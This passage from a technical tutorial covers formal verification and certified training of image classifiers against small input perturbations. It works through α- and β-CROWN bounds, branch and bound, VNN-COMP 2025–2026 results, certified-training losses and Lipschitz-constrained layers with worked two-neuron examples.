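The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. α-CROWN, which comes from *Fast and Complete*, searches for better slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every slope in this range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

The two-neuron network cannot show the benefit, because it uses only upper lines. Suppose instead that the margin is

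0.5 + ReLU(z) − z/2,

where z ranges from −2 to 2 and the last term reaches the output through a connection that bypasses the neuron. This equals 0.5 + |z|/2, so its true minimum is 0.5. With slope 0, the relaxed margin is 0.5 − z/2, which falls to −0.5 at z = 2. With slope 1 it is 0.5 + z/2, which falls to −0.5 at z = −2. With slope 1/2 the two terms in z cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5.

Better slopes can tighten the bound only so far. In the two-neuron network, even the exact minimum over both triangles is −0.5. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* found the same kind of limit in practice. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly still left a gap between certified and attacked radii.

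### Branch and bound

The relaxation needs no triangle for a ReLU whose input has a known sign, so each time branch and bound splits on an unstable neuron, it removes one triangle. Linear relaxation gives the following bounds for the two-neuron network at radius 1.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | −0.5 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
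| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | proved |

If x1 + x2 is negative, the first neuron is zero and the margin is 2.5 − h2. Since h2 is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5 and this case needs no further split. If x1 + x2 is positive, the first neuron equals x1 + x2. The upper line for the second neuron then gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is −0.5 at (1, 1), so this case must also be split on the second neuron. After that split, the margin is exactly 2.5 − x1 − x2 in one case and 2.5 − 2·x1 in the other, and neither falls below 0.5. Every case has a positive bound, which completes the certificate.

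At radius ε, the same three final cases all have a bound of 2.5 − 2ε, so branch and bound reaches the exact radius.

| Method | Bound at radius 1 | Largest ℓ∞ radius proved |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| linear relaxation | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| branch and bound | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Beyond 1.25 the search produces a counterexample instead, such as the point (1.3, 1.3) at radius 1.3.

On a real network the tree can grow quickly, so it is important to choose neurons whose split raises the bound a lot. Some verifiers split the input ranges instead. This works well for a controller with five inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image just once would give 2^3072 boxes.

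### What β adds

After a split on z, CROWN's last step still minimises over the whole perturbation set in each branch. In the example with the bypass, the margin in the branch z ≥ 0 is 0.5 + z/2. Its minimum over the full range of z is −0.5, at z = −2, which is outside the branch. Unless the minimisation also enforces the condition on z, the split gives no better bound than slopes of 0 and 1.

β-CROWN brings the condition into the bound. It subtracts βz from the margin, where β is a number that cannot be negative. Inside the branch z is at least zero, so the subtraction can only lower the margin, and a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin in that branch. With β = 1/2, the terms in z cancel and the bound rises to 0.5. In general, for a function f that bounds the margin from below,

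min of f(x) over x in B(x₀) with z(x) ≥ 0 is at least max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x in B(x₀) of f(x) − β·z(x) ],

where x₀ is the original image. In the branch z ≤ 0, the method adds βz instead. Each split neuron has its own β, and gradient ascent adjusts these numbers together with the slopes. The two-neuron network does not need them, because in each of its branches the lowest point already satisfies the conditions.

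Once every unstable neuron in a ReLU network has a fixed sign, the best values of β give the exact minimum for that branch, so the method is complete given enough time. It also avoids solving a separate linear program for each branch, because the bounds require only matrix operations, which a graphics processor can run for many branches at once.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it optimises the hidden-layer bounds and the final bound jointly. It also tightens the relaxation with extra inequalities, called cutting planes, and extends branch and bound to nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

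### Older exact solvers

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. It combines a logical search over the neurons' states with a solver for linear inequalities, and splits into cases only when the inequalities require it. NeuralSAT, a current verifier, also takes the SMT approach and uses failed branches to identify combinations of states it can rule out.

Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, giving each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). If a can take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints describe the triangle again. α,β-CROWN still uses this formulation for smaller networks, with l and u computed by α-CROWN.

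### The verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers each year at VNN-COMP, a competition that began in 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A benchmark is a group of related tasks whose time limits add up to at most six hours, for example 100 images with 3.6 minutes each. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. There is no bonus for finishing before the time limit. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 there, and the others score in proportion. Guessing that a property holds raises a tool's expected points only if the guess is right more than 15/16 of the time.

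The 2025 competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. A benchmark joined the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Eight teams entered and one withdrew, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. The table gives the regular-track scores of the seven tools ranked in 2025 and of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026.

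| Tool | Main method | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | several, including optimised slopes and branch and bound | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT search with computed bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
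| CORA | zonotopes with branch and bound | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | star sets | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | sampling | 593.3 | 450.8 |

Zonotopes and star sets are shapes that enclose a layer's possible outputs and, unlike boxes, capture how the neurons vary together. Vibecheck is a new tool that two developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

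### Results on image classifiers

The table lists α,β-CROWN's results on seven image-classification benchmarks in 2026. It shows the average where the limits vary or the report gives only a total.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time per task | Verified | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected networks, small images | 180 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
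| residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| networks from certified training | 60 | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| traffic signs, binary weights | 45 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The shares are weak evidence about ordinary test images, because the people who propose a benchmark also select its tasks. For CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the vision transformers, they removed images that a plain CROWN-style bound could certify. For the networks from certified training, they deliberately included images that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

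SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple and the winner each found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved no properties and the winner proved 127. The selection of images explains part of that gap. On a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and the winner 121, so splitting made almost no difference there.

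### Wrong answers

In 2025, the organisers counted 55 wrong answers from SobolBox, five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer acknowledges that its proofs are unsound. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the 2025 scoring with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding errors, they accepted more counterexamples, which refuted more of the claimed proofs. SobolBox then had 437 wrong answers, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17 and PyRAT two. α,β-CROWN had none in either count.

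In 2026 the winner gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers and nnenum gave 58. Not all of these are false proofs, since the organisers also count claimed counterexamples that fail the check. On the seven benchmarks in the table above, only a tool called Agate lost points, and its developer attributes its poor results partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

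A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. About 18% of the images in the CIFAR-100 benchmark have known adversarial examples, which were included to expose false proofs. The vision-transformer benchmark leaves out nearly all such images. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties in that benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those proofs may be correct, but the competition provides almost no evidence either way, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

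### Reading a verdict

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, so their output files use "unsat" for a verified property and "sat" for a counterexample. A "verified" result is a certificate if the verifier and its arithmetic are correct. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept proofs without checking them. Ladner and colleagues list a requirement for proofs that a separate program can check as a long-term goal. A counterexample refutes robustness only at the tested radius, and the classifier may still be robust around that image at a smaller one.

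A timeout leaves an image undecided. Undecided images do not count towards certified accuracy, so timeouts can distort comparisons between networks. Ladner and colleagues give results for two CIFAR-10 networks from certified training, each tested on 10,000 images at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and timed out on 6.58% of the images. The wider one had a certified accuracy of 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

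### Which networks remain out of reach

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every task for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but could not settle more than a third of the tasks for vision transformers with about 70,000. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let only a single pixel change, so most neurons probably keep the same sign. The transformer tasks let every pixel change by up to 1/255, and a transformer contains products and other nonlinear steps that are harder to enclose with lines than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team had already shrunk these transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the shrunken models classify only about 60% of unperturbed images correctly.

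A larger radius does not always make verification slower. For the two networks trained for radius 8/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on only about 1.3% of the images. These networks are probably easier to verify because their training constrained them more strongly, which also lowered their clean accuracy. They classify about 57% of clean images correctly, compared with 84% to 85% for the networks trained for 2/255. Across six networks from certified training, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks timed out at 1,000 seconds, so almost 35 days of computation produced no answer.

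Of the benchmarks in the table, the residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, are the most like ordinary image classifiers. α,β-CROWN left 20% of the selected CIFAR-100 tasks and 11.5% of the selected Tiny ImageNet tasks undecided, even though the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes verification easier.

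## Training networks that can be certified

Adversarial training makes a network hard to attack, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about the resulting network. Melis and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ radius 8/255. It classified 73.55% of the clean images correctly and 41.99% under AutoAttack, yet verification succeeded on none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. On their own, ten images are compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%. But in *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) also verified zero out of ten for each of ten adversarially trained networks, across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

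Unstable neurons cause much of the difficulty in certifying a network. Mao and colleagues estimated how many each training method leaves. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

Certified training puts the bounds into the loss. If L_adv is the loss that an attack finds and L_ver the loss computed from sound bounds, then

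L_adv ≤ max over x′ in B(x) of L(x′) ≤ L_ver.

Adversarial training lowers the left side of this inequality, and the original form of certified training lowers the right side. Most newer methods aim to lower a value between the two.

### From interval bounds to mixed losses

IBP gives a lower bound m_j on the difference z_y − z_j for every wrong class j. Training on IBP computes the cross-entropy from these bounds instead of from the scores:

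L_IBP = log(1 + sum over j ≠ y of e^(−m_j)).

The loss is small only if every bound is well above zero, so training has to make the network accurate and easy to bound at the same time. In an untrained network the intervals can explode from layer to layer, which makes training at the full radius unstable. The radius therefore starts at 0 and grows to its target over a ramp-up phase. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues let it grow for 120 of 240 epochs, or passes through the training images. The original version of the method from 2018 also shifted weight gradually from the clean loss to the bound, with κ falling from 1 to 0:

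κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_IBP.

Training can also use CROWN-IBP's tighter bound, either throughout or only to steady the early epochs, in which case a weight β falls during ramp-up in

β · L_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β) · L_IBP.

Both losses cover the whole perturbation set, and the wide intervals penalise the weights heavily. SABR, from 2023, computes L_IBP over only a small box inside the set. It first runs a PGD attack to find a damaging image x′, then places a box of radius λε around x′, with λ below 1, and moves the box if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set.

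TAPS cuts the network in two instead of shrinking the box, because interval errors grow exponentially with depth. It applies IBP to the earlier layers and then runs PGD inside the resulting box of hidden values:

L_TAPS = highest loss that PGD finds for L(g(h), y), with h in the IBP box,

where g stands for the later layers. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for every class, which makes it expensive on datasets with many classes. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

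MTL-IBP, which comes from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is simpler. It adds the two ends of the inequality with a weight α between 0 and 1:

L_MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP.

The two-neuron network gives an idea of the sizes involved. If it is a classifier with two classes, its loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), and at radius 1 the methods arrive at these values:

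| Loss | Margin it uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| successful attack (the true worst case) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| CROWN-IBP | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| TAPS, cut after the hidden layer | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.01 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.49 |

For SABR, the attack ends at the corner (1, 1), and the small box spans 0.8 to 1 in both inputs. In this box, h1 is at most 2 and h2 is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.3. TAPS does not help here because IBP's error arises before the cut, and only a linear layer follows it.

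SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP do not guarantee an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken any certificate, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student:

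L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x′)) + α · L_IBP.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher receives the clean image x and the student the attacked image x′. The formula is MTL-IBP's, except that the teacher's probabilities replace the single correct label in the adversarial part. With a single label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities give the margin a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the loss is lowest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25.

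CC-DIST, which De Palma published a few months earlier in 2026, has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values just before the final classification step. Its loss is

L_CC-IBP + w · sum over i of max{(u_i − t_i)², (l_i − t_i)²}.

CC-IBP is closely related to MTL-IBP. Here, w is a weight, and t_i is the teacher's i-th feature on the clean image. The limits l_i and u_i lie between the student's feature under attack and its interval bounds. CC-DIST therefore applies IBP to the student's imitation of the teacher as well, whereas AD-CERT does not use the teacher in the bounds.

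The teacher's robustness adds only a little to AD-CERT's result. When Melis and colleagues replaced the robust teacher with one trained on clean images, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 35.85% to 35.37%.

### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet training on tighter relaxations has often given worse networks. Jovanović and colleagues, cited by Melis and colleagues, argued in 2022 that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. CROWN's rule for choosing its lower line can cause such a discontinuity. Take the margin 0.5 + ReLU(z), where z ranges from −2 to u. Its true minimum is 0.5. If u is 1.99, CROWN uses slope 0 and the bound is 0.5. If u is 2.01, it uses slope 1 and the bound drops to −1.5. The interval bound is 0.5 in both cases. With CROWN, a tiny change to a weight can change the loss abruptly,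 and the gradient gives no information about the jump.

Training can also make interval bounds much less loose. These bounds are too wide for the two-neuron network but exact for a network such as 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), and minimising L_IBP tends to produce weights that keep the intervals narrow.

Mao and colleagues measure the effect by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds, which they compute on a local linear approximation of the network. A value near 1 means the intervals are almost exact, but also that training has severely constrained the weights. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to 0. At the larger radii, the relation was unclear. Tighter intervals therefore don't always mean higher certified accuracy, which fits the success of SABR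 and MTL-IBP at small radii.

Looser bounds do not always give better results, either. In Mao and colleagues' own tests, CROWN-IBP, the tighter method, reached a higher certified accuracy than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) and on Tiny ImageNet (22.14% against 19.82%). It did worse only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%) and, very slightly, on MNIST at 0.1. Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods thoroughly and found a larger lead for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, almost five points. Their search put most of the weight on the tighter bound at that radius and almost none at 8/255.

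CROWN-IBP is an imperfect test because it still uses intervals for the hidden layers. Mao and colleagues also mention an attempt to repair tighter relaxations with Gaussian smoothing, but the box relaxation was still the most effective choice for training. Discontinuity is probably part of the explanation. A larger perturbation radius makes more neurons unstable and so allows more jumps. This would fit the difference between 2/255 and 8/255, but the link is a conjecture.

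### Accuracy and what it costs

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The first five rows come from CTBench, a single library in which Mao and colleagues reimplemented and retuned the older methods. The rest come from the comparison Melis and colleagues published in June 2026.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
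| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever certified more | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
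| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in every column, and CC-DIST has the highest clean accuracy. The leads are small. At 8/255, AD-CERT is 0.43 points ahead of MTL-IBP, whose certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.90 points across training runs with three random seeds.

AD-CERT's network for 8/255 classified 36.69% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, and 35.84% have a certificate, so even a perfect verifier could add no more than 0.85 points. The loss is in the network's accuracy, which is 19.86 points below its teacher's on clean images and 5.30 points below under attack. Mao and colleagues found gaps of less than 0.8 points between attacked and certified accuracy for all six certified training methods they tested at this radius. At 2/255, AD-CERT's gap is 3.31 points, so better verification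 could still help there.

Progress at 8/255 has been slow. In 2021, Shi and colleagues reported 34.97% certified accuracy for an improved form of IBP, less than a percentage point below AD-CERT. SortNet, from 2022, reaches 40.39% with a different architecture, in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. Its clean accuracy at this radius is also slightly higher than AD-CERT's, so 35% is not a general limit for the task. At the smaller radii, however, SortNet is eight to ten percentage points behind AD-CERT.

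The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted 452 of 10,000 MNIST test images on which none of six certified networks could be proved robust at a perturbation size of 0.3. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be zero.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each method in the table has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and the table shows one choice of settings per method. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare the methods across the full range of this trade-off. For each method, they look for the Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other.

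One study tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with Bayesian optimisation. Each method had 300 trials per benchmark, 100 with each of three random seeds. The search varied about a dozen settings, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up and the training radius. Complete verification of every trial would have been far too slow, so the trials were scored with quick incomplete verifiers. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image on a selection of the best networks. This shortcut can miss good settings. The quick and complete scores ranked the final networks almost identically at 8/255, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the rank correlation was only 0.33.

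The next table lists the clean and certified accuracy of one tuned result per method. Kaulen and colleagues compare two points from most fronts with earlier work, and from each pair the table shows the point with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
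| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Tuning matters more than the choice between some of the methods. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods on Tiny ImageNet, SABR's clean accuracy was ten points higher than in CTBench and its certified accuracy almost eight points higher. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy shrank from 6.8 points to 1.8. The change of software probably doesn't explain these differences, because they also retrained several published configurations in their own library and mostly got similar results.

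At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front and differ little along the whole curve. Plain IBP is among the best choices at this radius when clean accuracy is the priority. At the two smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the combined front. SABR does better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP does better at high certified accuracy.

These figures are probably too high as estimates for new images. To stay comparable with earlier work, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using the same test images as for the final scores, a practice they call clearly problematic. They then repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but selecting the best of 300 trials on one test set would also be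 expected to inflate the original scores.

This changes how much we can conclude from a table of single configurations. On Tiny ImageNet, tuned SABR beats AD-CERT on both measures, 40.61% to 40.06% and 28.86% to 28.19%. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is higher than the best Kaulen and colleagues found for MTL-IBP, but only by 0.47 points at 2/255 and 0.10 at 8/255. They disregard differences below 0.5 points because results vary that much between seeds. The results being compared also come from two different training libraries. AD-CERT might also improve if it were tuned as extensively, since Melis and colleagues set α by hand.

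Their direct comparison with CC-DIST has a similar weakness. With AD-CERT's teacher and settings, CC-DIST reached 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, 5.4 points less than AD-CERT. CC-DIST's published result is 64.60%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. Large differences are safer to rely on, such as MTL-IBP's nine-point lead over IBP on Tiny ImageNet, which remains after 300 trials of each method.

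### Choosing a method and its weights

At a radius such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP is a sensible method to start with. An IBP training step takes about twice the computation of an ordinary step, while SABR and MTL-IBP take M + 2 times the computation of an ordinary step for an attack of M steps. Kaulen and colleagues got better results from IBP when the clean loss kept some of its weight to the end of training than when it faded out or was absent from the start, as in recent work. At smaller radii, MTL-IBP and SABR are worth the extra computation. Someone who already has a robust network of the same architecture can add it as a teacher with one more forward pass per step.

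The choice of training method also depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks from published configurations for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone. The IBP network had 53.21% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 50.09% and SABR 46.29%. At this radius, the newer methods have higher certified accuracy than IBP only with branch and bound, though their clean accuracy is about 12 points higher.

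Good weights differ by a factor of several hundred between radii. The ranges below come from sample configurations on Kaulen and colleagues' fronts, and the last column gives the values Melis and colleagues chose.

| Setting | α in MTL-IBP | λ in SABR | α in AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.012–0.029 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.001 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.005 |

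The search allowed values from 0.001 to 0.5 for both α and λ. Several of the best values are at the edge of that range, so better ones may lie outside it.

A practical way to set α is to start high and reduce it. Melis and colleagues tried eight values on Tiny ImageNet, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped steeply, so values of α below the point where it peaks are useful only to someone willing to give up certificates for clean accuracy. The training radius is also worth tuning, because a radius somewhat larger than the one to be certified often gave a better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

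Configurations can be compared under a short verification time limit, with the full limit saved for the final run. On CIFAR-10, verifying for at most 100 seconds per image gave nearly the same best configurations as 1,000 seconds, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it cut the total time from 1,311 hours to 208. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of about 250 seconds. Reducing the number of trials worsened the results more, although 50 trials per seed usually came close to the final front. All these choices should be made on images set aside from the training data, with the test set kept for one final run at the full time limit.

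## Networks whose sensitivity is limited by design

Certified training still leaves the proof to a verifier, which may spend 1,000 seconds on one image. If a network's design limits how fast its scores can change, a certificate takes a single division. The limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Most of this work measures changes by the ℓ2 norm, and so does this section unless it names another.

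### From a constant to a radius

Suppose L bounds the margin function m. A change of length r then lowers the margin by at most L·r, so the answer stays the same at every distance below

m(x) / L.

More often, L bounds the whole vector of scores. The difference z_y − z_j is the product of that vector with another that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This second vector has length √2, so the difference can change by √2 times as much as the score vector, and the radius becomes

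m(x) / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, gives the version for any ℓp norm, which replaces √2 with 2^(1−1/p). The scores come from one ordinary run of the network, and L is the same for every image.

Finding a network's smallest valid Lipschitz constant L is NP-hard, as Chiron and colleagues note, so methods multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants to get an upper bound. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU has constant 1.

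In the two-neuron network, the first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which multiplies the length of every vector by √2. The output layer subtracts h1 + h2, which can change by at most √2 times the length of a change in (h1, h2). Multiplying the two factors gives L = 2. Dividing the margin at the image, 2.5, by L gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.25, which is the exact value. Linear relaxation certified a radius of only about 1.04.

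The result is weaker for the ℓ∞ ball. In two dimensions, the corners of a square of radius ε lie at distance √2·ε, so the certificate covers squares of radius up to 1.25/√2, or 0.884. This is better than IBP and linear relaxation but short of the target of 1. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ loses far more when there are more pixels. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 contains only an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.65/255. Computing the constants in the ℓ∞ norm from the start doesn't help in the example, because each layer then has constant 2 and the radius is 2.5/4 = 0.625, the same as IBP's.

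### Why the product is usually too large

Suppose one layer turns (a, b) into (2a, b/2) and the next halves the first value and doubles the second. Together they return (a, b) unchanged, so their combined Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 4. For ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million. The bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true in an ordinary network.

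An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. It stretches no direction more than another, so the bound for a stack of orthogonal layers is exactly 1 at any depth. The first layer of the two-neuron network is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which helps explain why that network's bound was exact.

The choice of activation function also affects how tight the bound is. A network can compute the absolute value |t| as ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), but both layers then have norm √2, and multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2 for a function whose slope never exceeds 1. GroupSort avoids this overestimate by sorting the values within small groups of neurons, which doesn't change the length of the activation vector. With groups of two, it is known as MinMax. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that norm-limited networks with GroupSort can approximate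 any Lipschitz function with a single output. Nobody has yet proved this for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

### Training with an extra class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, trained ordinary layers to have a small product. Their method, GloRo, adds an artificial class with the score

z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (z_i + ε · K_ji),

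where j is the class with the highest ordinary score and K_ji bounds the Lipschitz constant of z_j − z_i. If z_j still exceeds z_⊥, no other class can overtake j within radius ε, and the answer has a certificate. Otherwise the classifier abstains. The artificial class is never the correct label, so the usual cross-entropy loss penalises answers that are wrong and answers that lack a certificate.

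GloRo estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix W by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose, rescales the result and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Since the estimate approaches the norm from below, stopping early makes the Lipschitz bound L too small and the certified radius too large. A few steps per update are enough during training, but the final certificate needs a converged value.

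On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, Leino and colleagues' GloRo network reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy, and certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. A standard network had 85.7% clean accuracy but no certified images.

The bound was still loose. The researchers searched for pairs of inputs with a steep change between them and found lower limits on the true Lipschitz constant that were 83% of the upper bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny ImageNet. If the lower limit were the true constant on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy would be about 64%. A local constant, which holds only near the image, could be smaller than the global one. But Leino and colleagues proved that whenever local constants certify a finite set of points, some other classifier certifies the same points with a single global constant, although training is not guaranteed to find that classifier.

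### Layers that cannot lengthen a change

Other methods compute the weights from free parameters θ with a formula that keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 for any θ. In the table, A = θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix that contains the row sums of the absolute values of θᵀθ.

| Layer | Formula | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | orthogonal |
| SOC | exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … | orthogonal |
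| BRO, used in BRONet | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | orthogonal (a reflection) |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | norm at most 1 |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | whole layer, constant at most 1 |

In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, t. The exponential produces a rotation by t radians, and the Cayley formula produces a rotation by 2·arctan(t) radians.

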